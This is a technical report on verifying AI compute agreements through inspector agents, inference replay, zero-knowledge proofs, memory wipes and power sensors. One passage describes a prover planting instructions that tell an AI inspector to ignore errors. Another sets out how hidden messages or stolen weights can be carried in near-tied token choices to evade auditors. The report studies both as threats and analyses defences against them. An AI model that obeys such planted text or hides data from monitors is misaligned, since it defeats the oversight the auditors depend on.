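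Checking whether a model is on an approved list is easy to automate, because its weights either match an approved entry or they don't. Deciding whether a conversation helped somebody plan a fraud or build a weapon is much harder. Internet platforms have filtered content automatically for decades, but simple filters look for keywords and patterns, which a prover who knows them can avoid. Cankaya therefore expects the audit room to run *inspector agents*, AI models that read a record and judge what it was for.

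AI companies already use something similar. Anthropic's system Clio analyses how customers use its model Claude and shows human staff only general summaries. It catches coordinated misuse, but Cankaya notes that Anthropic deliberately does not let Clio's findings trigger automatic penalties. An audit room would attach much heavier consequences to this sort of judgement.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) presents a prototype inspector that reads private files and reveals almost nothing about them. The verifier asks a question, such as whether a program implements the method described in a paper. A language model searches the prover's files, making up to about 50 requests per question, and answers only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A simple filter blocks any other output. In a test on the code behind 21 computer science papers, the system could tell the right code from the wrong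 code.

Each question has four possible answers and so reveals at most two bits, which limits a session of 40 questions to 80 bits. A verifier who asked for one bit of a 256-bit key in each question could still learn the whole key in seven sessions, unless the prover also limited the number of sessions or refused such questions. In the audit room the prover could refuse them in advance, because Cankaya would have the clusters check that both sides had signed a program before running it.

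Rowstron also relies on a trusted execution environment that both sides trust, and its prototype sends some of the private data to an outside AI company for difficult questions. Rival states would not accept either. The inspector software could still run on the separate clusters of an audit room, as long as the model runs there too.

The main danger is *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions to an AI model in the text it reads. A prover could plant a line in its files telling the inspector to ignore errors. Rowstron concludes that no filter can reliably keep such lines out, because the inspector has to read the raw files to judge them. Limiting the inspector to four possible one-word answers doesn't help either, since the attacker only needs it to give the wrong one. Rowstron's system instead keeps a signed, hashed log of everything the inspector read, so the prover can't later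 deny supplying the text.

This protection is stronger in Cankaya's design than in Rowstron's, which encrypts the detailed log so that only the prover can open it. In Cankaya's audit room, the verifier keeps the hashes and can challenge the same record again years later, when better software is available. A prover who plants an instruction today therefore has to fool every future inspector, which is a serious deterrent for a party that wants to stay undetected. It doesn't protect against a violation that benefits the prover before the better software is available.

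AI inspectors also make it harder for the clusters to agree. If each party used a different model, one planted instruction would be less likely to work on them all, but the models would often disagree about borderline cases. Under unanimity every disagreement blocks a verdict, and the fault budget allows only about eight a year. Using the same model in every cluster would make disagreements much rarer, but an instruction that worked on one cluster would work on all of them. Each cluster could instead run all three parties' inspectors and combine their answers by a fixed rule, such as flagging a record if any inspector objects. The clusters would then reach the same verdict, as long as they could reproduce each model's output exactly.

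Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day, even with sparse sampling, so false alarms would be frequent. An inspector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless records would raise 1,000 false alarms per million.

Harack and colleagues suggest using human assessors for cases that software can't settle. The assessors would work in the neutral data centre and send out one bit per judgement, perhaps by raising a flag visible from outside. Because their memories can't be wiped, they might have to accept a ban of several years on working for any government or major AI company, or in extreme cases live in isolation. Few people would agree to these terms, and those who did could review only a handful of the disputed records.

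## Checking a computation by re-running it or proving it

A challenged record contains a prompt, an answer, and the prover's account of how its servers computed the answer from the prompt. The auditors can test that account with a *replay*, running the declared computation again and comparing the results.

Each party's small trusted computer sends this heavy work to untrusted accelerators without the prover's claimed output. Cankaya calls the trusted computer the *instructor* and the accelerators the *executor*.

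### One answer, step by step

Suppose the gateway recorded the question "What is the capital of Peru?" and an answer of three tokens: "Lima", a comma and "Peru". The instructor keeps the answer in its own memory and sends the executor the question, the declared model's weights and the settings of the original run. The executor calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until it has three tokens. The instructor compares these tokens with the recorded answer.

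A match on such a short answer proves little. Almost any model would answer "Lima", so a forbidden model would pass, and a corrupted executor could guess the answer without running anything. Cankaya therefore suggests that the prover also record a hash of an *activation tensor*, an array of intermediate values from inside the model. A different model would produce different values, and nobody can guess a 256-bit hash. The instructor withholds the hash along with the tokens.

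Besides checking the hash, the auditors must establish that the approved model would have chosen the tokens in the output. Otherwise, as *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out, a dishonest provider could write any text it liked, run that model over it afterwards, and record genuine activations.

A corrupted executor without the answer might still pass by colluding with the prover, so Cankaya's claim that it can pass only by computing correctly is too strong. The prover supplies the settings and could hide the answer in them. A 64-bit random seed can hold three tokens at about 17 bits each, and a long list of software versions can hold a whole hash. The instructor can block this by accepting only settings from a short list, checking the weights against the approved list, and requiring seeds from a joint coin-flip like the one in the gateway.

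A shared backdoor is harder to stop. If the same factory made the chips in the prover's servers and in the verifier's executor, a code word in the prompt could make both alter the calculation in the same way. The executor would then reach the false result even if the answer were withheld from it. The verifier could repeat part of the sample on a different kind of processor, but only if that processor can reproduce the original result exactly.

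### Why replays differ

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

In the first line, rounding removes each 0.4 as it is added. In the second, the two 0.4s are added together first, and their sum is large enough to change the total.

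An accelerator splits long sums into pieces and adds the pieces in parallel. The hardware fixes the order within the smallest pieces. On Nvidia's A100, for example, a circuit adds eight products at a time to a running total. Above that level, software chooses the order based on the size of the arrays, which depends on the *batch size*, the number of requests the server is processing together. One customer's answer can therefore change with the number of requests from other customers.

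These tiny differences can change which token the model picks when two tokens have almost the same score. Once a replay picks a different token, it continues from a different text, and the two answers diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always picked the highest-scoring token.

### Exact replay

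*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that most of this variation isn't random. Cankaya ran unmodified versions of two popular inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, on rented Nvidia GPUs. When he kept the conditions the same, the results matched to the last bit, even on cards from different cloud companies. In one test, he ran a model ten times on each of seven GPU products and found no variation between runs on the same product.

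The exception was the *atomic* operation, in which each parallel worker adds its piece to the total as soon as it finishes. The order of addition then depends on the workers' exact timing, so a log of the settings isn't enough to reproduce it. In Cankaya's tests, this affected only some models with weights compressed to integers. For one of them, switching to a different routine fixed the problem.

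For everything else, an exact replay is possible if the prover logs:

- the hardware type, down to the product, since even Nvidia's A100 and A40 gave different results
- the exact weights, in the compressed form that the servers used
- the parallel layout, meaning how the servers divided the model among chips, both for reading the prompt and for generating the answer
- the software versions, including any custom code
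- the batch size at every step

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and logging it takes one whole number per step. If a batch mixes requests at different stages, the log must also record each request's stage and length. The auditors also need the random seed and the sampling settings. In Cankaya's tests, the content of the other requests in a batch never affected the result, so the instructor could replace that content with dummy text to keep other customers' messages away from the executor.

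The list may still be too short. *Vosti* (2026) reports mismatches in vLLM and in SGLang, another inference program, even in the modes meant to give repeatable results. The tests varied, among other things, how the server divided long prompts and whether it reused earlier work on an opening that prompts shared. A prover might have to log these choices as well, or give them up.

Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia GPUs, so a computation can be replayed without the original type of chip. The program cuts off digits where the chip does, adds numbers in the same order, and looks up the values of some functions in tables he recorded from real chips. The table for exponentials alone takes up 4 gigabytes. He tested the program on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In one part of one layer, it predicted all 71 million intermediate values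 for a 4,000-token text bit for bit. A run through all 36 layers also matched.

The remaining gap was on the H100 with texts shorter than about 250 tokens, for which Nvidia's standard library sometimes uses unpublished routines. In one such case, 38% of the values from one step differed. Most frontier models are also mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Cankaya found that repeated runs of several such models were identical, but his program doesn't yet imitate them. It also doesn't cover training or other manufacturers' chips.

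*ReplayAudit* (2026) reproduced all 2,100 tested steps of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its deterministic arithmetic changed the models' accuracy by at most 0.011 percentage points. Reproducing the pretraining of a frontier model across thousands of chips would be much harder.

Imitating a GPU in software is slow, but sampling makes it affordable. Cankaya considers a daily sample of 3,200 conversations of 6,000 tokens each, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, the replay takes

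2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

About three modern server processors could do that in a day. He thinks the imitation would multiply the work by at least ten, which would raise the number to at least about 30. A sample ten times as large, with conversations of 100,000 tokens, would take thousands of processors.

### Software that ignores the batch size

A prover could avoid logging the batch size by using routines that always add numbers in the same order. Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early version from Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and a later one by about 34%. Cankaya gives about 20% for the early version. He also cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reports minimal overhead for its model DeepSeek-V4.

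*LLM-42* (2026) describes another approach, in which the system generates text in the normal way, repeats the calculation in a fixed order before releasing the text, and goes back if the two results disagree.

But routines whose results don't depend on batch size also remove evidence of unreported work. If a prover slips an extra request into a batch, perhaps for a forbidden project, ordinary routines round the other answers differently because the batch is larger, and an exact replay can reveal the request. Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement could require the prover to use routines whose results depend on batch size. Some extra requests would still escape detection, because neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, sometimes gave identical results in his tests.

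### Judging an inexact replay

If the auditors can't reproduce every bit, they can check whether the differences are small enough to have an innocent cause. DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", does this for tokens. Many inference programs choose a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the auditors have the random seed, they can recreate the noise, and their totals should differ from the prover's only by rounding.

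Suppose the replay gives "blue" a total of 7.31 and "green" a total of 7.29, but the recorded answer contains "green". Rounding could explain this gap of 0.02, but a gap of 3 would be much more suspicious. DiFR averages the gaps over many tokens, counting matching tokens as zero, and compares the result with averages from honest runs on various GPUs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens per configuration. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. DiFR needed 300 tokens to detect almost perfectly that a provider had compressed a model's weights to four bits. Detecting subtler compression of the model's working memory took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A variant that compares activations detected the four-bit weights from two tokens.

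The method was weaker when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs. With that mixture, its standard score couldn't reliably detect a small increase in the largest model's randomness setting, from 1.0 to 1.1, but it could when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

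DiFR is fast because the verifier feeds the question and the recorded answer through the model in a single pass, which typically runs three to five times faster than generating the answer again. In the audit room, however, this would give the executor the answer that the instructor is supposed to withhold, and a corrupted executor could then give every recorded token a high score. The instructor can prevent this by requiring each set of scores before it reveals the next token, but doing so gives up the single pass and its speed.

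### Messages hidden in the rounding

A check that tolerates small differences also lets the prover send hidden messages. When two tokens are almost tied and the auditors would accept either, the prover's server can pick one to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The text still reads normally, and the gateway lets it through.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) measured how much information could escape in this way if an attacker took over an AI company's servers. At each position, they counted the tokens that their check would accept, since a choice among *k* tokens can carry at most log₂ *k* bits. In tests on 500 prompts from real chats, the check reduced the information an attacker could secretly send from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, to less than 0.5% of what an unchecked server could send.

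Cankaya and colleagues convert this percentage into bits. The model has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so a free choice of token carries about 17 bits, and 0.5% of 17 is just under 0.1 bits. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden capacity is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

The prover could send out a one-terabyte model (8 × 10¹² bits) in 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days, at 40 million bits a second. Cankaya guessed 100 bits a second for the gateway's other leaks, a rate 400,000 times lower.

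Rinberg and colleagues draw a more reassuring conclusion from the same measurement. In their example, the check increases the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200. But they assume the servers send out one terabyte a day. At four bytes per token, the cluster above produces about 140 times that much.

The 0.1-bit figure is an upper limit, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real leaks to be much smaller. Only about 2% of the tokens in their tests were near-ties. If each offered two choices, the capacity would be 0.02 bits per token, and the theft would take about 12 days. However, they tested ordinary prompts, and an attacker could look for prompts that produce more near-ties.

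Exact replay would remove the tolerance. One altered token would make a record false, so the prover could hide data only in records it hoped the verifier would not check. If it filled those records with arbitrary tokens at 17 bits each, sending a terabyte would take about 4.7 × 10¹¹ tokens, or 1.4% of the cluster's output in one day. With 300 checks a day, the verifier would have about a 98% chance of catching at least one false record. Spreading the leak over years would barely change that chance, because a slower leak would face more checks. Text that looked normal would carry fewer bits per token, so it would need more false records. But a covert project that needed only one false answer a day to report its conclusions would almost certainly escape detection.

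The prover could also leak data without falsifying anything. It could run a request with 1,000 different seeds and send whichever answer contained the right signal, which would leak about 10 bits per answer. The replay would still match, so this is another reason not to let the prover choose the seed.

Batch size gives the prover a similar freedom. The prover could run the same request in batches of different sizes, keep the output it preferred, and log that batch's size truthfully. This affects only near-ties, so 0.1 bits per token is still a reasonable upper limit, and the repeated runs would use up computing time. To close the channel, the parties would have to fix the batch size by a rule or require software whose output doesn't depend on it, which would make unreported requests harder to find.

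Cankaya and colleagues also suggest letting the gateway choose the tokens. The server would send the gateway the scores of about 50 likely tokens, and the gateway would add just enough noise to mask rounding differences before returning its choice. They estimate that this would add microseconds to the roughly 30 milliseconds it takes to generate a token. Rinberg and colleagues propose a simpler rule for the server, such as taking the alphabetically first token whenever several are almost tied.

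### Proofs in place of replays

For a replay, the verifier's computers have to read the prover's plaintext. A *zero-knowledge proof* would make that unnecessary, and Cankaya treats it as a second plan in case the technology matures. Such a proof convinces the verifier that the prover has secret data *w* for which

C(*x*, *w*) = *y*

without revealing *w*. Here C is an agreed computation, and *x* and *y* are public. In an audit, the public part could include the challenged hash and the fingerprint of an approved model, while the weights and the customer's text stayed secret.

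The prover translates the computation into equations between polynomials, and the verifier tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 agree at no more than 1,000 points, so if the verifier picks one of 2⁶⁴ points at random, a false equation has less than a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of passing. The prover must commit to its numbers before learning which point the verifier picked, and extra random values keep the numbers hidden.

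The prover does nearly all the computation. In 2024 the system zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model. Generating the proof took 388 seconds, checking it took 2.4 seconds, and the proof was 183 kilobytes.

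Karvonen and colleagues call such proofs impractical, citing an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days. That estimate is based on a separate proof for every token. In an audit, the answer already exists, so one proof can cover all the tokens in a single pass, as Cankaya assumes.

One GPU can therefore produce 86,400 ÷ 803 ≈ 108 proofs a day, and 100 GPUs can produce about 10,800. If none fails, the rule of thumb for clean samples implies with 95% confidence that at most 3 ÷ 10,800, or about 0.03%, of that day's records are false. The 100 GPUs would be 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000.

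Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because it ran on a faster GPU, but it doesn't yet hide the secret data. The paper also reports that FlashProve, which does hide the data, takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter and token on an H100 GPU with 24 processor cores. The table shows how many GPUs the same 0.03% bound would require.

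| Proof | GPU time per proof | GPUs for 10,800 proofs a day |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 13 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | 100 |
| zkLLM, model 100 times larger, if cost grows with the square root of size | 8,030 seconds | 1,000 |
| zkLLM, model 100 times larger, if cost grows in proportion to size | 80,300 seconds | 10,000 |
| FlashProve's rate, 13 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | 15 seconds | 2 |
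| FlashProve's rate, 100 billion active parameters, 6,000 tokens | 336 seconds | 42 |

Only the first row is a measurement. Cankaya uses the square-root rule because zkLLM's overhead followed it on the models tested, but those were far smaller than frontier models. FlashProve's rate comes from texts of 1,024 tokens, and longer texts would require more computation per token. Such figures also depend heavily on the set-up. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports its own run of zkLLM, which used a different version of the software and a different type of A100 card and took about 25 minutes, nearly twice the published time.

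Other methods require less computation but give weaker guarantees. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of a model's layers and scales to a model with 70 billion parameters, though most of its timings come from single runs. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds. It relies on an assumption about how models' internal values differ, whereas zkLLM relies on cryptography. That assumption may be good enough for a cloud customer, but a state laboratory would have years to look for exceptions to it.

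### What proofs leave unsolved

A proof covers only the computation that the prover presents. It can't show that the servers did nothing else, so the verifier would still need the gateway to make the records complete. The prover must also prove the hash calculation, to show that the proof's secret text is the text behind the challenged hash. The GPUs that make the proofs are accelerators too, so the verifier would want to know what else they were doing.

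Floating-point arithmetic is a harder problem, because these proofs work with whole numbers. zkLLM closely approximates the original calculation. For the 13-billion-parameter model, a standard measure of prediction error rises only from 6.520 to 6.528. But the results are not identical, so the verifier would again have to accept near-ties, which would reopen the hidden channel. *Sable* specifies every rounding step and proves the result exactly, but that helps only if the prover's servers perform the same calculation for customers. Cankaya's imitation of a GPU could in principle run inside a proof, but nobody knows how much computation that would add, and he lists it as an open problem.

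Proofs may also reveal more than a state would like. zkLLM and similar systems hide a model's weights but require its architecture, such as the number of layers, to be public. Cankaya cites a method that hides the architecture too, but only for convolutional networks, an older type used mainly for images. Some proof systems depend on secret numbers generated during set-up, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Rival states would need to generate them jointly or choose a system without such a set-up, whose proofs are usually larger.

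Finally, a proof can't show what a conversation was for. The prover could run an agreed screening model on the text and provide a second proof that it returned "harmless". The verifier would then know that the screening model had run correctly, but not that its classification was right.

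## Timed questions about what a machine holds in memory

The gateway and the replays check what leaves a cluster but reveal little about what stays inside. The prover might be training a forbidden model there whose weights never cross a monitored link. In a *memory challenge*, the verifier's device requests the contents of a randomly chosen location in a server's memory and times the reply. A server that has to fetch or recalculate the data will reply later than one that already holds it.

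A challenge can show that declared data is present. Suppose the prover says a server is running an approved model, and the verifier's device requests block 7,345,112 of the weights. The verifier's staff can't check the reply because the weights are secret, but a network tap could hash it like any other traffic, and the hash could be checked later in the audit room. A prover that had swapped in a forbidden model would have to reload the approved one before the deadline, and loading a terabyte over a 400-gigabit link takes 20 seconds. But a server with enough memory could hold both models.

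To rule that out, the verifier has to show that the server has no spare memory. The verifier has the server fill all its memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. A server that can return any piece on time has almost no room for anything else. The procedure is also a *memory wipe*, because it overwrites the memory's previous contents. The server can't do useful work until the procedure ends.

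Regular wipes would make covert training much harder, because training gradually builds up changes to a model's weights, and a wipe destroys those changes unless the prover has moved them elsewhere. If an agreement limited each rack to sending 10 megabytes a second, moving a terabyte of changes would take 28 hours, so a daily wipe would keep destroying most of the work.

### When the delay can be measured

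Cankaya estimates that a server reads its own memory in about 70 to 200 nanoseconds (ns). Reading another server's memory over a fast data-centre network adds about 1,000 to 2,000 ns. Random timing variation in the network card makes the measurement less precise, but with software that bypasses the operating system, this variation is only about a tenth of the added delay.

Suppose the verifier's device sits right at the server's network port, and the trip in and out of the server takes 1,000 ns:

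local reply: 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 ns

fetched reply: 1,000 + 1,500 = 2,500 ns

If the random variation is around 150 ns, a deadline of 1,800 ns separates the two almost perfectly.

The verifier can't detect the difference from a single reply if the device is too far away. With several busy switches in between, reply times might vary by 10,000 ns. Averaging 400 replies would reduce the variation to 10,000 ÷ √400 = 500 ns, making a constant extra delay of 1,500 ns detectable. But if the server held 95% of the data and fetched the rest, the average would rise by only 75 ns, and the verifier would need about 160,000 replies to notice.

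The verifier also has to know how long an honest reply takes. If the prover slowed the server by 2,000 ns while the verifier was calibrating the test, the prover could later remove the slowdown and use those 2,000 ns to fetch data.

Distance gives the verifier some protection because the prover can't remove the delay it adds. Light needs about 5 ns to cross a metre of glass fibre, so a helper a kilometre away adds at least 10,000 ns to the round trip. For a server ten metres away, distance adds only 100 ns. The rest of that server's delay comes from network cards and switches, which a state might be able to speed up. Timing is therefore strong evidence against help from outside the building but weaker evidence against help from the next rack.

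Cankaya knows of no demonstration, at any level of a data-centre network, that a timing device can tell one server's memory from another's. He also expects that GPUs in one tightly connected group may be impossible to tell apart. One device per group would cost far less than the hardware it monitored, but one per server would be expensive.

### Filling the memory

The data used to fill memory has to be random because a server could store a regular pattern in a few bytes and use the remaining space for something else. The simplest method is to send random data from outside. Amodo Design, the hardware firm that tested traffic hashing, considered this for its first wiping experiments, which samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*. A rack's memory and drives can hold about 500 terabytes in total, and sending that much over a 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours.

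Amodo Design instead had the machine generate the data from a short random seed, using a method from *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024). The machine calculates a long series of *labels*, each of which is a hash of its position and several earlier labels. If the machine discards a label, it must recalculate many earlier ones to recover it, which takes too long to meet the deadline. The verifier can calculate the labels it plans to request without storing all the data.

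The experiments allowed 1 millisecond for a reply. The processor in the test server could calculate 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 in that time, so Amodo Design chose labels that need at least 65,536 hashes to recalculate. That is only 1.6 times what the processor could manage, so a prover who had secretly installed one twice as fast might be able to recalculate a label in time. A shorter deadline would make this much harder, since the same processor could calculate only 409 hashes in 10 microseconds.

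A millisecond is also long enough to fetch an answer from a neighbouring server hundreds of times, so all connected machines have to be full at the same moment. Otherwise, the prover could move its hidden data from one to another ahead of the wipe. If every machine in the group is full, it doesn't matter which of them answers, so the verifier doesn't need the fine timing that nobody has demonstrated. It only has to exclude help from outside the group, by timing or by disconnecting the group's cables.

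Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, trace software for provable erasure back to 2010 and report that until 2019 every such method assumed the device had no outside contact. Bursuc and colleagues proved that this isolation is unnecessary if any outside helper is too far away to reply in time.

### How many questions to ask

The sampling formula from the start of this report also applies here. If a tenth of the filling is missing, 66 random questions have a 99.9% chance of hitting a gap. Gil-Pons and colleagues give a similar figure for the methods of Bursuc and colleagues, where 71 timed questions guarantee the erasure of 90% of an 8-kilobyte memory, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that a cheat succeeds.

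A tenth of a large server's memory could still hold a model. For a server with a terabyte of working memory, 3,000 correct answers give 95% confidence that less than about a gigabyte is missing. Lowering that limit to a megabyte takes three million correct answers. Asking the questions one after another, at a millisecond each, would take 50 minutes.

Honest servers will sometimes reply late, which limits the test's precision. If one honest reply in a thousand missed the deadline, the verifier would have to tolerate that rate. A prover could then keep a thousandth of the filling elsewhere, freeing a gigabyte of memory, and its late replies would look like ordinary faults.

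### The first wiping experiments

Amodo Design began with a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer. Its program wiped all of an attached drive and more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of working memory. The hardest part was working out which memory the program could safely overwrite, because a mistake crashed the operating system.

The firm then measured hashing speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 GPUs. Filling 130 gibibytes as one large unit would have taken more than 60 hours, because the processor would have had to calculate about 2,000 times as many labels as it could store. Dividing the memory into many small sections greatly reduced the work. samdorey estimates from the measured speeds that filling all the working memory in one compute tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Amodo Design has not yet wiped such a tray.

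Drives are much slower to fill. Amodo Design filled a one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second. The speed dropped sharply after about 12 gibibytes, and filling the whole drive took about 1 hour 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of drives in a GB200 system would take about 24 hours. Writing to several drives in parallel might shorten this considerably, and the firm plans to test it.

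| | Working memory only | With drives |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated time to fill a GB200 system | 43 minutes per tray, all trays at once | about 24 hours |
| Computing time lost if wiped daily | 3% | all of it |
| Computing time lost if wiped weekly | 0.4% | 14% |

Cankaya assumes that a 256-GPU unit brings in $100,000 a day, so a daily 43-minute wipe would cost about $3,000. These figures leave out the questioning and the restart. To put a machine back into use, the operator has to load a fresh operating system and the declared model, and the gateway would have to record those files so that the prover couldn't reload its hidden work along with them.

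Moving the drives out of the AI servers and into separate, more closely watched machines would avoid the 24 hours. Amodo Design is considering such layouts, though it still listed memory wiping among its projects in summer 2026. Cankaya also mentions a forthcoming paper on "computational accounting", in which an auditor on the network fills all of a machine's working memory and sends it questions that it must answer by a deadline.

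### Where earlier systems put the clock

Security researchers have long used timing to find malicious software on devices they can't trust. In 2010, Jakobsson and Johansson proposed *memory-printing* for phones in *Retroactive Detection of Malware With Applications to Mobile Platforms*. The phone fills its free working memory with pseudo-random data, so any hidden program has to move some of that data to flash storage. Reading from working memory took 20 ns, while reading from flash took about 1,000 ns. A cheat could make the phone slower but not faster, and the phone didn't time itself. The phone mast could do the timing, but network delays varied, so Jakobsson and Johansson preferred the SIM card as the clock.

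*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to an Nvidia A100 GPU. Its program keeps every part of the GPU busy while calculating a checksum of its own code, which leaves no idle capacity. A normal run took 0.4941 seconds on average. Adding one do-nothing instruction to the program's main loop raised the average to 0.4977 seconds, a detectable difference.

That test left out one planned defence, in which the program rewrites itself as it runs to stop an attacker from checksumming a clean copy. With the defence on, the GPU reached only 75% of its peak speed, which left more room to hide extra work. Ivanov and colleagues expect network delay to expose a cheat who passes the task to a faster GPU elsewhere, if the runs are short enough. But run times in the published test varied by about 0.9 milliseconds, roughly 600 times the delay of fetching data from a nearby server.

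The most precise of these systems worked on the smallest memory. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) tested 192 kilobytes of fast memory on a small ARM computer board. The board read this memory 500 times in random order, which took 9.6 seconds. A hidden instruction would have to swap places with the genuine data on every pass. Even at 2 microseconds per swap, this would add 1,000 microseconds over 500 passes, while normal runs varied by only 185. The tests caught every simulated attack, though one of the three statistical methods also flagged 9% of runs with no attack. A single pass over the board's full 4 gigabytes took 28 minutes.

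| System | What it checked | Position of the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-printing | a phone's 128 megabytes of working memory (estimated time: about a minute) | phone mast or, preferably, the SIM card |
| SAGE | about half a megabyte of code and filler on a GPU | a protected program on the same server's main processor |
| TrustCheckpoints | 192 kilobytes on a small computer board | a separate microcontroller on a direct cable |

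In all three, the clock worked best inside the device or right beside it. All three were also designed to catch malicious software on hardware that the owner had not altered, but in a rival's data centre the attacker owns the hardware. SAGE requires trust in the GPU, its driver and Intel's protected processor environment, and Doku and Dinda assume that an attacker can't modify the board.

### What timing can't settle

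A wipe proves that memory is full only if the verifier knows how much memory there is. A prover could install a memory module with twice the capacity on its label and set the server to report only half, so someone has to check the hardware and look for hidden drives.

Ordinary drives are also a problem because they contain spare flash cells, which replace worn ones and which normal software can't overwrite. If the spare cells made up 7% of 15 terabytes, they could hold about a terabyte, enough for an entire large model. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo Design hasn't yet worked out how to wipe it.

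The verifier must control the clock and choose questions that the prover can't predict. If the prover knew the questions in advance, its server would need to store only the answers. The prover must make sure that the clock doesn't leak secrets. Exact reply times could carry hidden messages in their last digits, as timestamps could at the gateway, so the device should probably report only whether each reply met the deadline.

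A wipe always leaves some memory untouched, because the wiping program itself needs memory to run. samdorey thinks the unwiped part could be kept below one gibibyte in total. That is far too little to store a frontier model, but it could hold about 270 million tokens of text, so a covert research project could keep its notes and results from one wipe to the next.

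## Power meters and other sensors that read the workload from outside

Hidden work that never crosses a monitored link still uses electricity and produces heat. Baker and colleagues therefore propose a layer of analog sensors that would measure the machines' power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. The verifier would compare the readings with the work the prover declared. The full layer is only a proposal, though researchers have tested parts of it on single GPUs.

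A few ordinary electricity meters could measure the power use of a whole data centre, and a meter on each power distribution unit could measure that of individual servers. Precise readings for each accelerator might require a redesigned server, with a sensor between the chip and its power supply. The closer the sensor is to the chip, the less power the verifier has to estimate and subtract for fans and network equipment. But one sensor per chip would mean making and installing millions of devices. Wherever the meters are placed, inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

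### Accounting for the computing

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to analyse the readings, all of which rely on replays or similar checks to confirm that the declared work took place.

The simplest check is to count hours. If the meters show that a group of accelerators was active for 1,000 chip-hours, and the declared work should take 600 when run efficiently, the prover has to explain the other 400. It is hard to judge what counts as efficient, because AI chips use anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of their capacity, depending on the task and the software. An honest prover with slow software might be unable to account for all its hours.

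The verifier could also convert the measured energy into a number of operations, or compare power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared work. If the verifier compares patterns, the prover might find a way to compress a job into fewer hours while keeping its usual power pattern.

Baker and colleagues expect that a prover could get around this layer until researchers make substantial progress. Researchers still need to develop, among other things, the sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and reliable models of how much power a given job should draw. Even then, they think the layer would suit a period when a small share of undeclared computing is not a major concern.

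### How much work an energy total can hide

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work on an Nvidia A100 would be consistent with a given energy total. In the declared 16-bit number format, one operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. The chip's overhead, the power it draws apart from computing, ranged from about 60 to 101 watts.

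Suppose the prover declares 131 trillion operations a second, which is 42% of the chip's capacity in that format.

| | Highest honest power draw | Prover's cheapest way to do the same work |
|---|---|---|
| Declared operations | 287 watts | 144 watts |
| Overhead | 101 watts | 60 watts |
| Total | 388 watts | 204 watts |

The verifier can't object to any reading up to 388 watts, so a prover that does the declared work for 204 watts has 184 watts left for hidden work. The cheapest operation, in an 8-bit format, takes 0.51 picojoules:

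184 ÷ (0.51 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 361 trillion operations a second

That is 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the declared format, which is possible because 8-bit operations run twice as fast. It is a worst case, and there may be no single schedule that combines all the favourable values. But the team also ran a real attack, which hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity while using the same energy as an honest run.

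Replays can shrink the gap, because they let the verifier measure how much energy the declared work needs. With a small allowance for differences between the two sides' hardware, the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.34. However, the verifier would also have to know the prover's clock speed, which affects the voltage and therefore the energy per operation. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, the worst case stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick it up, but nobody can do this yet.

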